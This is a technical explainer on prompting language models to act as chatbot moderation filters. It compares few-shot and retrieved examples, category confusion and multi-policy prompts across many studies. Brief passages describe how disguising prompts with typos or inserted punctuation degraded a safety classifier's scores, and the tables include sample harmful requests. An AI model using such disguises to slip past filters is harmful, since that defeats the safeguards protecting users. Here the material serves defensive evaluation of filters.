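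The cap on length also made the examples unlike much of the real traffic. In a sample of 1,000 exchanges from Anthropic's chatbot, the input averaged about 19,300 tokens. Short examples can't show the model what a harmful request buried in a long document looks like.

An operator can copy the method with a few hundred labelled messages, but should check the filter's apparent mistakes before adding them to the prompt. Suppose 2% of the labels are wrong and the zero-shot filter judges 95% of messages correctly. Out of 10,000 messages, the filter will disagree with the label on about 490 because it is wrong and about 190 because the label is wrong. More than a quarter of the apparent mistakes would then be correct verdicts, and using them as examples would teach the filter the labellers' errors. Messages used as examples also have to stay out of the test set, or the filter will be tested on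 messages whose answers are in its prompt.

### More flags, right and wrong

In other experiments, examples made the model flag more texts, and some of the extra flags were wrong. *Culture Matters in Toxic Language Detection in Persian* (2025) gives a simple case. GPT-3.5 Turbo, by then an old OpenAI model, gave yes-or-no verdicts on three kinds of toxic language, with up to three examples in the prompt. The F1 scores, in percent, were:

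| Examples | Violence | Vulgarity | Hate | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77 | 44 | 72 | 64 |
| 1 | 75 | 54 | 80 | 69 |
| 2 | 76 | 55 | 80 | 70 |
| 3 | 75 | 49 | 78 | 67 |

The gain for hate came entirely from recall. With two examples, the model caught 86% of hateful texts, up from 64%, while its precision fell from 83% to 74%. Lowering the threshold of the zero-shot filter might have had a similar effect, and F1 alone isn't enough to rule that out. Examples slightly reduced performance on violence, which the model already handled fairly well.

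The third example lowered the scores in every category. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's finding that more examples generally help. One poor example makes up a third of a set of three, so the drop may reflect the choice of that example more than the number of examples.

An earlier study, *LionGuard* (Foo and Khoo, 2024), tested the effect of examples by removing them from a prompt. Foo and Khoo wanted language models to label training data in Singlish, an English-based creole spoken in Singapore. Their full prompt explained local slang, gave labelled examples and told the model to reason step by step. They removed these elements one at a time and had four large models label 200 difficult forum texts, 143 of them unsafe. The full prompt gave the best F1, so the examples seem to have helped even when the prompt already explained the slang.

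This result is hard to interpret because Foo and Khoo calculated F1 only on texts where all the models gave the same verdict, so each change to the prompt could also change which texts counted. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 labelled nearly every text unsafe, and further changes to the prompt didn't help, so examples evidently don't correct every model's strong bias toward one answer. Llama 2 caught every unsafe text with a precision of 73%, compared with the 71.5% it would have had by flagging all 200 texts.

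*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent comparison, and it tests whether examples can replace a detailed policy. The team labelled 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky by hand. The posts combine text and images, so they differ quite a bit from chat messages, but the study used current models and a real platform's rules.

One of its prompts contained the full policy, about 3,000 words long. Of these, 242 words defined the labels, 1,574 gave the general principles and 1,198 set out detailed rules and exceptions. The alternative prompt kept only the label definitions and added ten posts for each of nine harmful labels, along with ten safe posts. The researchers tried random examples and "prototypical" ones, whose embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a post's content) were closest to the average for their label.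 Most models did better with the prototypical examples. These are the results on 1,000 posts drawn at random from the platform:

| Model | Prompt | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | Full policy | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Prototypical examples | 0.31 | 0.92 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Full policy | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Prototypical examples | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
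| GPT-5.6 Terra | Full policy | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Prototypical examples | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.42 |

Majumdar and colleagues conclude that the best models do about equally well with either prompt. The models' F1 scores are similar, but two of the three models behaved quite differently when given examples. Gemma 4 caught far more of the unsafe posts and wrongly flagged roughly twice as many safe ones. GPT-5.6 changed in the same direction, while Gemini 3.5 hardly changed. Only about 27 of the 1,000 posts were unsafe, so Gemma 4's rise in recall amounts to six or seven posts. The increase in its false alarms, from about 25 to about 50, is based on somewhat larger numbers.

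Results on the other posts were similar. On 1,000 posts that Bluesky had already moderated, of which human reviewers judged 84% unsafe, the models' F1 stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 with every prompt. On a harder set of unmoderated posts that closely resembled moderated ones, adding examples raised GPT-5.6's recall from 0.86 to 0.95 but lowered its precision from 0.72 to 0.63 and its F1 from 0.79 to 0.76. None of the three models flagged any of 1,000 safe posts from verified organisations when given the full policy, but GPT-5.6 flagged about nine of them when given examples.

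Several features of the experiment could explain the extra flags:

- The example prompt left out the detailed rules, which include exceptions such as harsh but substantive criticism. In the tests without examples, adding these rules roughly halved the share of posts that models flagged.
- The full set of examples contained 90 harmful posts and 10 safe ones. Majority-label bias could have pushed verdicts towards "harmful".
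- The harmful examples carried Bluesky's own labels, and human reviewers judged about one in six of the platform's moderated posts to be safe. Some of the examples may therefore have taught a stricter standard than the one the researchers used for scoring.
- The open models, including Gemma 4, couldn't fit all the examples in one prompt. Each post went through three calls, one for each group of labels, and a harmful verdict in any of them was enough to flag it. If each call wrongly flagged 2% of safe posts independently, the three together would flag almost 6%.

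Majumdar and colleagues did not separate these effects. None of their prompts combined the full policy with examples, so their study provides little evidence about adding a few balanced examples to a policy that is already complete. It does show that examples are a usable substitute for detailed rules with some models. Examples and detailed rules each improved on label definitions alone, although the rules did so more consistently. Among the open models, only Gemma 4 used the examples effectively, and the Qwen models did worse with examples than with the full policy. The examples also made Gemma 4 about 6.5 times slower, largely because it had to process many extra images.

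An operator who already has a detailed policy therefore has reason to keep it and test whether adding examples helps. Replacing the policy with a large collection of past decisions would probably cost more and produce more false alarms.

### When examples lower accuracy

Summaries of this research can make few-shot prompting sound more effective than the individual comparisons do. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a survey, states that few-shot prompting can make general models perform as well as fine-tuned specialists, citing work on hate speech and emotion detection. That may be true on those benchmarks, but the effect of few-shot prompting depends heavily on the model and the task.

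The clearest losses come from a different task, the classification of court decisions. Ovcharov (2026), in *Tokenizer Fertility and Zero-Shot Performance of Foundation Models on Ukrainian Legal Text*, tested seven large models on 273 Ukrainian decisions, with no examples and with three. In one task, the models had to identify the type of case, such as civil or criminal. In another, they had to identify the outcome, such as whether the court had granted or denied the claim. The examples changed accuracy by the following numbers of percentage points:

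| Model | Case type | Case outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +1.5 | −8.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −6.2 | +0.7 |
| Mistral Large 3 | −0.7 | −6.2 |
| Nemotron Super 3 | −4.4 | −12.8 |
| Nova Pro | −5.9 | +0.4 |
| Qwen3 235B | +1.1 | −26.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.0 | +2.9 |

On each task, four of the seven models lost accuracy, but not the same four. No model gained on both, and only Qwen3 32B lost on neither. The larger Qwen model, which has a nearly identical tokenizer, had the worst result in the table. So an operator who has found that examples help one model can't assume they will help its replacement, even within the same family.

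Qwen3 235B's score fell 26 points, from 93.8% to 67.8%. The correct outcome was "granted" in 84.2% of the decisions, so always answering "granted" would have beaten the few-shot model by about 16 points.

The proportions of the labels in the examples evidently weren't the main problem, at least for the two worst-affected models. Ovcharov had chosen the examples from the rarer outcomes, which might have led the models to expect those outcomes too often. To test this, he gave the two models five examples in roughly the natural proportions, four "granted" and one "denied". The losses remained, at 15.8 points for Nemotron and 26.4 for Qwen3 235B.

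He also varied the instructions given to Qwen3 235B, writing them in English or in more detailed Ukrainian. Accuracy with examples was 60.1% in both cases, still far below the zero-shot result. Accuracy with the original Ukrainian prompt was 49.1% in this test but 67.8% in the main experiment. The paper doesn't explain this difference, so it's unclear exactly how much the examples lowered accuracy.

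Ovcharov favors the explanation that, because Ukrainian words take many forms, a few examples may lead a model to look for particular forms. This is possible, but he did not run the same task in a language with simpler grammar. Three models also did slightly better on case outcomes when given examples in Ukrainian. The explanation would have to account for why examples interfere with some models so much more than others.

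Court decisions are much longer and more formal than most chat messages, and identifying how a case ended is a different task from judging danger, so a chat filter probably won't lose 26 points because of a few short examples. A smaller loss is more plausible, especially when the filter already works well. Ovcharov's models classified the type of case with 94.5% to 98.9% accuracy without examples, which left little room for improvement. The same was true, to a lesser degree, of GPT-3.5 when it judged violence in Persian. Without examples, its F1 was higher for violence than for any other category, and violence was the only category in which examples never helped.

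### Small models and chat messages

Operators usually want a small, fast model for the filter, but most of the models in these experiments are large. In Majumdar and colleagues' study, the smallest open general-purpose model with a stated size has 24 billion parameters. Llama Guard is small, but it was trained specifically for this job. There appear to be few published tests in which a general-purpose model with under about 10 billion parameters judges chat messages with examples in its prompt.

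In 2023, Inan and colleagues tested the untuned Llama 2 zero-shot on ToxicChat, a set of about 10,000 samples from real conversations between people and chatbots. The model produced only malformed output, so they set its AUPRC to zero, compared with 0.626 for Llama Guard. They don't report trying examples, which might have shown the model the required format. Small models now follow format instructions far better, so this failure is weak evidence about how a filter built today would perform.

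The most relevant result for newer small models comes from Krishna Kumar, who measured an average gain of 21 percentage points on hate speech with eight examples. However, the zero-shot prompt contained no policy, and the models did hardly better than random guessing with it. A filter with a clear written policy should perform better without examples, so adding them should help less.

*Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* (2025) tests Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2 7B on detecting harmful content, using a zero-shot prompt and prompts with one to 128 examples, doubling the number each time. This design suits the question better than most because it can show whether performance keeps rising or levels off after a few examples, which a single few-shot prompt can't. But the models date from July 2024 or earlier, and newer versions of all three families were available by the time of the study.

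For chat between people, *Efficient Toxicity Detection in Gaming Chats* (2025) compares a zero-shot prompt with one that contains five labelled messages. Its test set is a random sample of 100 messages, 32 of which are toxic. This is too small to compare two prompts reliably, although the paper describes it as large enough for comparing methods. If a filter labelled 90 of the 100 messages correctly, its true accuracy could plausibly be between about 83% and 94%. Each additional toxic message that a filter catches raises its recall by about three percentage points.

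An operator can test the examples without an enormous dataset by running the prompt with and without them on the same messages and counting the verdicts that change. Suppose that, of all the dangerous messages, the filter catches 7% only with the examples and 2% only without them. Adding the examples then raises recall by five points, say from 85% to 90%. The operator would need about 280 dangerous messages to detect this change by the usual standards (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect). With only 32, the operator would see about two new catches and perhaps one new miss, which could easily happen by chance. The test also needs enough safe messages to show whether the false positive rate has risen, preferably including ordinary ones from the chatbot's own traffic as well as hard negatives.

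## Experiments that choose examples for each message

A fixed set of six examples can't resemble every message a chatbot receives. An operator can instead keep a library of labelled messages. For each new message, software then adds the few most similar ones to the prompt. Researchers call these retrieved examples. The library can hold thousands of messages because only a few enter the prompt at a time.

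### Finding similar messages

Retrieval adds a search before the usual classification:

1. An embedding model converts every message in the library into an embedding, or list of numbers. The operator does this once and stores the results.
2. When a user's message arrives, the same model converts it too.
3. Software ranks the library entries by how closely their embeddings match the new one.
4. It inserts the nearest few, with their labels, into the prompt.
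5. The filter model classifies the message as usual.

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For two embeddings *a* and *b*, it is

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

The numerator multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the products. Dividing by the denominator removes the effect of their lengths as vectors. The result is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have little in common.

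Suppose a user asks "How do I get into my ex's phone without the passcode?" and the search returns these entries, with invented similarities:

| Library message | Label | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| "How do I get into my old phone without the passcode?" | safe | 0.94 |
| "How do I get into my wife's phone without the passcode?" | unsafe | 0.93 |
| "My daughter forgot her tablet's PIN. How do we reset it?" | safe | 0.78 |
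| "How can I read my boyfriend's texts without him noticing?" | unsafe | 0.74 |

The top two examples differ only in whose phone it is. That detail decides the label but barely affects the similarity, because the other words are the same. If the software retrieved only one example, the prompt would contain a safe question almost identical to the new one, and the filter might let the new one through. With both examples in the prompt, the model can infer that ownership matters and that the question about the ex's phone should get the same label as the one about the wife's.

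In *Class-RAG* (2024), Chen, Shen and colleagues at Meta described a system that guarantees a mix of safe and unsafe examples. It checked prompts for image generators against a library of about 7,000 examples, half of them safe. To avoid near-duplicates, the researchers grouped similar prompts and kept the most central one from each group. For every new prompt, the system retrieved the two most similar safe examples and the two most similar unsafe ones, each with a short explanation of its label.

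The classifier was an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model fine-tuned on prompts in this format, so Class-RAG is a trained classifier that also uses retrieved examples. On ordinary test prompts from its training dataset, retrieval couldn't improve the ranking, because the same model fine-tuned without it already had a perfect AUPRC of 1.000. Retrieval helped when the researchers disguised prompts with typos, extra punctuation and similar changes. Averaged over the original and disguised versions, the AUPRC was 0.938 with retrieval and 0.908 without.

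### Better ranking or a different threshold

Retrieved examples can improve a filter's ranking of messages or just change how many it flags. Mazzoni and Failla designed their October 2026 study to distinguish these effects. They tested two System One Models, Jev and Laya. These models read text and instructions as a language model does, but directly return a choice, a probability or a score. Each model judged the same posts with and without the five most similar labelled posts in its input.

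The main measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful post scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It is 0.5 for random scoring and 1 for perfect ranking, and it doesn't depend on the threshold for flagging a post. The table gives each result without examples, then with them. F1, accuracy and the share of posts flagged are in percent. The flagged shares for Bluesky are calculated from the reported precision and recall.

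| Posts | Model | AUROC | F1 | Accuracy | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLID (tweets) | Jev | 0.789 → 0.816 | 62.3 → 64.6 | 69.7 → 74.0 | 47 → 40 |
| OLID (tweets) | Laya | 0.800 → 0.702 | 62.0 → 56.1 | 74.5 → 52.9 | 34 → 74 |
| HateXplain | Jev | 0.749 → 0.755 | 64.5 → 66.3 | 56.3 → 63.3 | 81 → 67 |
| HateXplain | Laya | 0.604 → 0.515 | 57.3 → 59.3 | 56.1 → 43.3 | 61 → 97 |
| Bluesky | Jev | 0.902 → 0.940 | 71.8 → 79.6 | 84.4 → 87.4 | 25 → 32 |
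| Bluesky | Laya | 0.658 → 0.723 | 46.7 → 53.8 | 62.2 → 50.5 | 41 → 77 |

Jev ranked posts better with examples on all three datasets, though the gain on HateXplain was tiny. Laya improved only on Bluesky.

Laya's F1 on HateXplain rose by two points even though its ranking fell almost to chance. About 42% of the posts are offensive, so a filter that flagged every post would have an F1 of 59.2%. Laya flagged 97% of all posts and scored 59.3%.

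Accuracy can also mislead, because it depends on the threshold for flagging a post. With examples, Jev's accuracy on HateXplain rose by seven points, but its AUROC rose by only 0.005. Without examples, Jev had flagged 81% of the posts, nearly twice the share that were offensive, and the examples made it less strict. Raising the threshold could probably have produced much of the same gain. On Bluesky, Laya's accuracy fell by almost 12 points although its ranking improved. With a new threshold, the version with examples could well be the better filter. A fair comparison holds the false positive rate constant, as in Anthropic's test of fixed examples.

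Retrieval can also change the result by narrowing the possible answers. In another test, the models had to identify which community rule, if any, a Reddit comment broke. When Jev could choose from all of a community's rules, examples raised its exact-match accuracy from 48.4% to 53.6%. Limiting the choice to rules that appeared in the retrieved examples raised accuracy further, to 58.2%. But Jev then identified the right rule for only 28.7% of violations, down from 43.9%, because that rule was often missing from the list. Half of the comments broke no rule, so Jev could still raise its overall accuracy by labeling more of them as non-violations.

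With the full list of rules, the gain from examples was larger in the six biggest communities, at about 12 points. Their libraries were probably more likely to contain a close match. A separate check in these communities found a similar gain when the examples came only from training data.

### Retrieved examples compared with fixed ones

Jev's results show that retrieval can beat a zero-shot prompt, but a good fixed set of examples might do as well. Bonagiri, Li and colleagues (2025) leave the same question open in *Towards Safer Social Media Platforms*. They had language models label YouTube videos as harmful or harmless from their titles. For each title, their software chose as examples up to 14 labelled titles that together covered as much of that title's content as possible. They report gains of 5 to 10 percentage points over zero-shot prompting. GPT-4o mini went from about 69% to 78%,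 and Mistral 7B from 65% to 71%. Llama 2 13B gained only about two points in one of the paper's tables, but another table gives it a much higher score. Eight examples worked about as well as 14.

The zero-shot prompt in this study didn't define "harmful", and the dataset's unusual definition included clickbait and videos of people playing games. The models could hardly have guessed this policy, so the examples had to convey it. Adding written definitions to the prompts with examples raised accuracy by at most 0.37 points. Bonagiri and colleagues don't report results for a prompt with definitions but no examples, which might have closed much of the gap between zero-shot and few-shot accuracy.

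A newer study appears to compare fixed and retrieved examples directly. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Case as Judge*, present CaseLaw, a moderation system from the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu, and compare it with several alternatives. One test used 5,000 prompts for image generators, divided equally among a safe class and four harmful ones. For the safe class, the results in percent were:

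| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 48.4 | 51.2 |
| "Fixed few-shot" | 65.6 | 68.2 |
| Fine-tuning | 80.0 | 82.0 |
| Class-RAG | 83.0 | 84.3 |
| CaseLaw | 85.4 | 88.2 |

Despite its name, the "fixed few-shot" method also retrieves examples for each item, and only its library stays fixed when the policy changes. Its 17-point gain over zero-shot is therefore evidence that retrieval helps. The further improvement with Class-RAG mostly reflects training, since fine-tuning without retrieval already reached 80.0% and 82.0%.

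Lu and colleagues ran all the baselines they compared with their own method, and their version of Class-RAG looks much weaker than the original. It misclassified about 16% of safe prompts, whereas Chen and colleagues reported only 3 errors on roughly 8,200 safe prompts from the same source. The rerun had to choose among five classes instead of two, but that alone seems unlikely to explain the gap.

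Retrieved examples did worse than fixed ones in Majumdar and colleagues' Bluesky study. When they replaced the fixed "prototypical" posts with the ten posts for each label that were most similar to the post being classified, F1 on randomly drawn posts dropped sharply because the models flagged too many posts, especially as "rude".

Jev did better with retrieved examples on posts from the same benchmark, and how the researchers chose the examples may explain the difference. Mazzoni and Failla retrieved the five nearest posts whatever their labels, so if four of the five were safe, that suggested the new post was safe too. Majumdar and colleagues kept the mostly harmful mix of labels from their fixed set, so the mix gave no such clue. Their safe examples also came from verified organisations, and an ordinary user's joke might resemble a moderated insult more than a government announcement.

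The video study supports part of this explanation. Its models generally did better when the software chose examples by relevance alone than when it forced equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones. The proportion of harmful examples among those retrieved can help indicate whether the new message is harmful, provided that the library is reasonably balanced. Balance is still a sensible precaution in a fixed set, because its proportions are unrelated to the new message. Nobody has tested this explanation on the Bluesky posts.

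### Changing the policy by editing the library

With retrieval, an operator can change a filter's behaviour without retraining the model or rewriting the prompt. If the filter keeps blocking nurses' questions about overdoses, the operator can add several such questions to the search index with the label "safe", and the filter can use them immediately.

Chen and colleagues tested this with prompts from outside Class-RAG's training data. On one set, the AUPRC was only 0.229 with the original library. Adding 1,691 examples, some from the same source as the test prompts, raised it to 0.791. However, the test was favourable because all the unsafe prompts came from one dataset and the safe ones were captions from a collection of photographs. A retrieved caption could therefore help the classifier recognise another caption, even if the classifier could not identify what made the other prompts dangerous.

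CaseLaw relies on its library even more heavily and does not use a language model for the final judgment. A model first extracts the main claim and the riskiest phrases from a post. The software then finds the 16 most similar cases and assigns the most common label among those that are similar enough to the post. If none are similar enough, the post goes to a human reviewer.

To simulate a change of policy, Lu and colleagues added four exemptions to rules on hostility between men and women, including one for factual discussion of a single person. This changed the labels of 10,000 of their 50,000 posts. After they updated the cases, CaseLaw's average recall across four risk levels fell slightly, from 83.9% to 82.8%. The recall of a language model that retrieved cases with the old labels fell from about 65% to 54%.

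The experiment shows that an outdated library is a problem, though the researchers didn't test how well that language model would have done with updated cases. An operator who changes the written policy but keeps the old cases may give the filter examples that contradict its instructions.

Updating a library can also take far more work than editing a sentence in a policy. CaseLaw's library held 40,000 cases, and about 8,000 of them needed new labels if the changed labels were spread evenly. Lu and colleagues suggest finding the affected cases with similarity and keyword searches, then having moderators check them. A prompted filter with a clear policy could probably work with a much smaller library, since the policy already covers the easy cases.

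### Wrong labels and missing cases

A wrong label in a fixed set of examples can affect every verdict, while one in a library affects only messages similar enough for the mislabeled example to be retrieved. A general test may therefore not reveal the problem, even if it severely affects the verdicts on those messages.

Chen and colleagues tested an extreme case by swapping every label in Class-RAG's library and removing the explanations. The classifier then flagged 99.5% of the safe prompts but passed only 12.3% of the unsafe ones. The researchers attribute the low second figure to Llama 3's safety training. Real libraries contain far fewer errors, but the difference suggests that labeling a safe message "unsafe" does more harm than the opposite mistake. One such error could lead the filter to block many similar harmless questions.

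A search returns the nearest entries even when none is relevant. On the outside prompts, averaged over original and disguised versions, Class-RAG scored 0.303 with no examples and 0.235 with four from its original library. The poorly matched examples apparently lowered the score. An operator can set a minimum similarity, as CaseLaw does, and use the zero-shot prompt when no example meets it.

Lu and colleagues also varied the composition of the library while keeping its size at 40,000 cases. When the most common label had eight times as many cases as the rarest, CaseLaw's average F1 fell from 83.8% to 69.3%. It fell by about as much when three quarters of the cases had near-duplicates. CaseLaw counts votes, so a language model that reads the examples may be less sensitive to these imbalances. But if 0.5% of a chatbot's messages are dangerous, a library copied straight from its logs would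 hold 199 safe messages for each dangerous one, a far greater imbalance than eight to one.

Mazzoni and Failla warn that past decisions can also carry bias. If moderators were stricter with messages in one dialect, retrieval would bring up those decisions whenever someone wrote in that dialect. The operator can at least see which cases influenced a verdict and correct them.

### What remains unknown about chat messages

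These studies classify social media posts, video titles and prompts for image generators. The prompts are most like a chatbot's incoming messages, because people type them to get something from a model, but they are mostly short descriptions of a scene. None of the experiments shows how much retrieval helps with ordinary chatbot conversations.

The meaning of a chat message often depends on earlier messages. "And how much for someone who weighs 60 kilos?" could follow a question about a children's medicine or about a poison, and its embedding alone doesn't distinguish the two cases. The software could embed the last few messages together, but then the earlier topic might largely determine which examples the search finds. Long messages pose a similar problem, because one dangerous request in a pasted document may have little effect on the embedding of the whole text.

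Chatbot users also have a reason to disguise their requests. With the enlarged library, Class-RAG's AUPRC on the outside prompts fell from 0.791 to 0.318 when the researchers inserted punctuation inside words. They didn't measure how much of the drop came from the search and how much from the classifier. An operator can check the search by disguising a few known dangerous messages and looking at which examples it returns.

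## How closely related categories reduce reliability

Some messages are hard to classify even when nobody has disguised them, because they fall near the line between two categories or between safe and dangerous. Suppose a chatbot's policy has categories for self-harm, violence, hate and privacy, and the filter has to label these four messages:

| Message | Plausible labels | What decides the label |
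|---|---|---|
| "I've started cutting again. How do I stop?" | safe or self-harm | Whether the category includes people asking for help |
| "How many sleeping pills are too many?" | safe or self-harm | Whether the user wants to avoid an overdose or take one |
| "Write a note telling the family at the mosque to leave town or else." | hate or violence | Which category covers threats against a religious group |
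| "Find out where my ex lives so I can make her pay." | privacy or violence | Whether the policy goes by the request or its purpose |

The operator can settle three of these cases by adding a sentence to the policy, such as "A threat against a religious group counts as hate." The question about sleeping pills stays uncertain because the message doesn't include the user's reason for asking. A longer policy or more examples can't supply that reason, so the operator can only use them to specify which mistake they would rather risk.

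### The right verdict with the wrong category

A confusion table counts how often a filter gives each possible label to messages whose correct label is known. The one below, with invented numbers, covers 100 messages about self-harm, 100 about violence and 100 safe ones that resemble them:

| Correct label | Filter answers "self-harm" | Filter answers "violence" | Filter answers "safe" |
|---|---|---|---|
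| Self-harm | 70 | 22 | 8 |
| Violence | 6 | 88 | 6 |
| Safe | 5 | 5 | 90 |

The filter catches 186 of the 200 dangerous messages, a recall of 93%, but it names the right category for only 158, or 79%. The 28 mix-ups do no harm if the software blocks all dangerous messages in the same way. But if it answers messages about self-harm with a crisis helpline and blocks violent ones with a plain refusal, 22 people who wrote about hurting themselves get a refusal, and six who wrote about hurting someone else get a helpline number.

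Confusing two categories can also let through a message that should be blocked. A chatbot for crime writers might allow violence but block hate, so a hateful threat that the filter labelled as violence would pass.

Similar categories can also cause misses by splitting the probability between them. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), a paper from Alibaba, describes a guard model that outputs a category code. The software flags a message only if the probability of the most likely category reaches a threshold, which was 0.5 for prompts in the paper's tests. Suppose the request to find an ex-partner gets 0.42 for threats, 0.38 for privacy and 0.20 for safe. The dangerous categories add up to 0.80, but neither reaches 0.5 alone, so the message passes. An operator can avoid this by adding up the probabilities of all the dangerous categories before applying the threshold. Llama Guard doesn't have this problem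 because it outputs "safe" or "unsafe" before it names a category.

Current models still mix up categories fairly often. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026), a project on guard models for images and text, tested its own 8-billion-parameter model on 3,900 harmful examples with 15 possible categories. The model named the right category for 76.7% of them, compared with 73.3% for GPT-5.4. It recognised 88% of the examples about risky financial practices but only 53% of those about false beliefs. Its most common mix-ups were between closely related categories. It labelled unfair content as toxic in 26 cases and fraud as a violation of personal property in 25. These two mix-ups account for less than 6% of its 910 errors, so clearer definitions for one or two pairs of categories would not have helped much.

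A correct verdict doesn't prove that the model found the dangerous part of the message. *TRACE* tested how well 18 guard models could quote the evidence for their verdicts. The 8-billion-parameter YuFeng-XGuard did best, but for prompts its quotations matched the reference evidence with an F1 of only 11.7%, compared with 88.3% for its verdicts. Guard models learn mainly to give labels, so a lack of training in quoting may explain some of this failure.

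### When two policies divide danger differently

A guard model can also look inaccurate because the test draws its categories differently from the policy the model learned. Inan and colleagues measured Llama Guard's results by category by putting a single category in the prompt. In such a test, only messages from that category count as dangerous, and the filter should pass everything else, including messages that are dangerous for another reason. On Meta's own test prompts, the AUPRC for the overall verdict was 0.945. For the separate categories it was:

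| Category | AUPRC | Prompts in the full dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Regulated or controlled substances | 0.944 | 566 |
| Criminal planning | 0.927 | 3,915 |
| Violence and hate | 0.857 | 1,750 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.842 | 89 |
| Guns and illegal weapons | 0.798 | 166 |
| Sexual content | 0.692 | 283 |

The test set was a random quarter of the dataset, so the self-harm score is based on only about 22 self-harm prompts. AUPRC also tends to be lower for rare categories, so the scores in the table don't show which categories are harder. For the same reason, some of the gap between the category scores and the overall score would exist even if Llama Guard never confused one category with another.

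When Inan and colleagues tested Llama Guard on OpenAI's moderation texts, the two policies divided content differently. OpenAI separates hate, hate that calls for violence, and violence, but Llama Guard had learned them as a single category. If the prompt covers only violence, Llama Guard may give a high score to a hateful text that contains no violence. The test counts this as an error, although an operator who blocks both categories would want the text blocked anyway. Llama Guard's own policy also had no specific guidance on harassment, graphic violence or sexual content involving minors, which are separate categories for OpenAI. Llama Guard performed worse on individual categories than overall on the same texts, and adding examples to the prompt narrowed the gaps.

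Inan and colleagues scored competing services more leniently. When they tested a service on one category, they left out texts that were dangerous for other reasons. They acknowledge that this may remove hard negatives and make the results too optimistic. Scores by category are therefore comparable only if the tests treat neighbouring categories the same way.

### Several policies in one prompt

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) gives the results of the company's exact-match test, in which the prompt contains several policies, alongside results on ToxicChat. In percent, they were:

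| Model | Exact match under several policies | F1 on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3 | 79.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6 | 79.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b, without the extra training | 32.5 | 76.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b, without the extra training | 32.1 | 75.9 |

These numbers come from different tests with different metrics, so they don't show that adding policies nearly halves a filter's accuracy. The exact-match test used OpenAI's internal data and counted a result as correct only when the model was right under every policy. For ToxicChat, the model followed one short prompt and gave a single verdict on each message. Exact match also counts the safe messages that a filter correctly passes, which F1 ignores.

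A model can score 46% and still have good accuracy on each policy. For example, with ten policies and independent errors, a model that was right about 93% of the time on each would get roughly that score. OpenAI doesn't report how many policies it used.

Comparing the models within each test is more informative. The extra training raised exact-match accuracy on the internal test by 14 points for the larger model and 12 for the smaller one, but raised F1 on ToxicChat by only 3 and 4 points, respectively. Training a model to follow written policies may therefore help most when it has to distinguish between several of them, although the internal test may also have resembled the training data more closely.

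### Rules that depend on other rules

Real policies contain exceptions, so a filter may have to read several rules together. A pharmacy's chatbot might block questions about lethal doses, allow them from nurses, and block even ordinary dosage questions if the user has mentioned suicide. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *SafePyramid*, tested this ability with 1,000 conversations between users and a chatbot. They paired each conversation with three policies of increasing difficulty, and the model had to list every rule that the conversation violated:

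- Level 0 has about 16 independent rules. For some of them, called decisive rules, the conversation contains enough evidence to settle whether it breaks the rule. The others are distractors, which concern the same topic but don't apply.
- Level 1 has about 29 rules. It adds exceptions, which can waive another rule, and conditional rules, which can make another rule stricter.
- Level 2 has about 33 rules of the same types, rewritten in invented terms so that the model has to learn the concepts from the policy.

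The researchers let models read the whole policy at once or judge one rule at a time. They then counted how often the resulting list of violated rules was exactly right, in percent:

| Model | Method | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Whole policy | 54.0 | 35.3 | 12.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | One rule at a time | 47.8 | 51.5 | 12.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Whole policy | 58.1 | 30.4 | 13.7 |
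| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | Whole policy | 38.6 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | One rule at a time | 46.5 | 42.3 | 8.0 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | Whole policy | 36.8 | 2.3 | 0.0 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | One rule at a time | 37.5 | 28.4 | 5.2 |
| FlexGuard (8 billion parameters) | One rule at a time | 26.7 | 6.2 | 1.4 |
| DynaGuard (8 billion) | One rule at a time | 6.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| ShieldLM (14 billion) | One rule at a time | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

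Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop from level 0 to level 1 to the exceptions and conditional rules, but for GPT-5.5 the larger number of rules could explain most of it. If its errors were independent, GPT-5.5 would need to judge about 96% of rules correctly to get all 16 right 54% of the time. With the same accuracy, it would get all 29 right about a third of the time, close to the actual 35.3%. At level 2, its implied accuracy falls to about 94% per rule, so the invented terms seem to make the task harder.

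The same calculation suggests that gpt-oss-safeguard-120b did get worse at judging individual rules, from about 94% correct at level 0 to 87% at level 1. Judging one rule at a time raised its level 1 score from 2.0% to 42.3%, higher than GPT-5.5's score with the whole policy. But Zhang and colleagues had also organised the relevant parts of the policy for each rule in advance. An operator who splits a policy into separate questions without attaching the right exceptions to each would probably see a smaller gain.

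At level 0, nearly all the errors involved decisive rules. Many occurred because the model matched a keyword without checking who had said it or whether the speaker had denied it. A filter could make the same mistake with "My ex texted me that he'll kill me. What should I do?" The message contains a threat, but the user is its target. At level 1, models often applied an exception because one phrase seemed to fit it, even though the rest of the conversation ruled it out.

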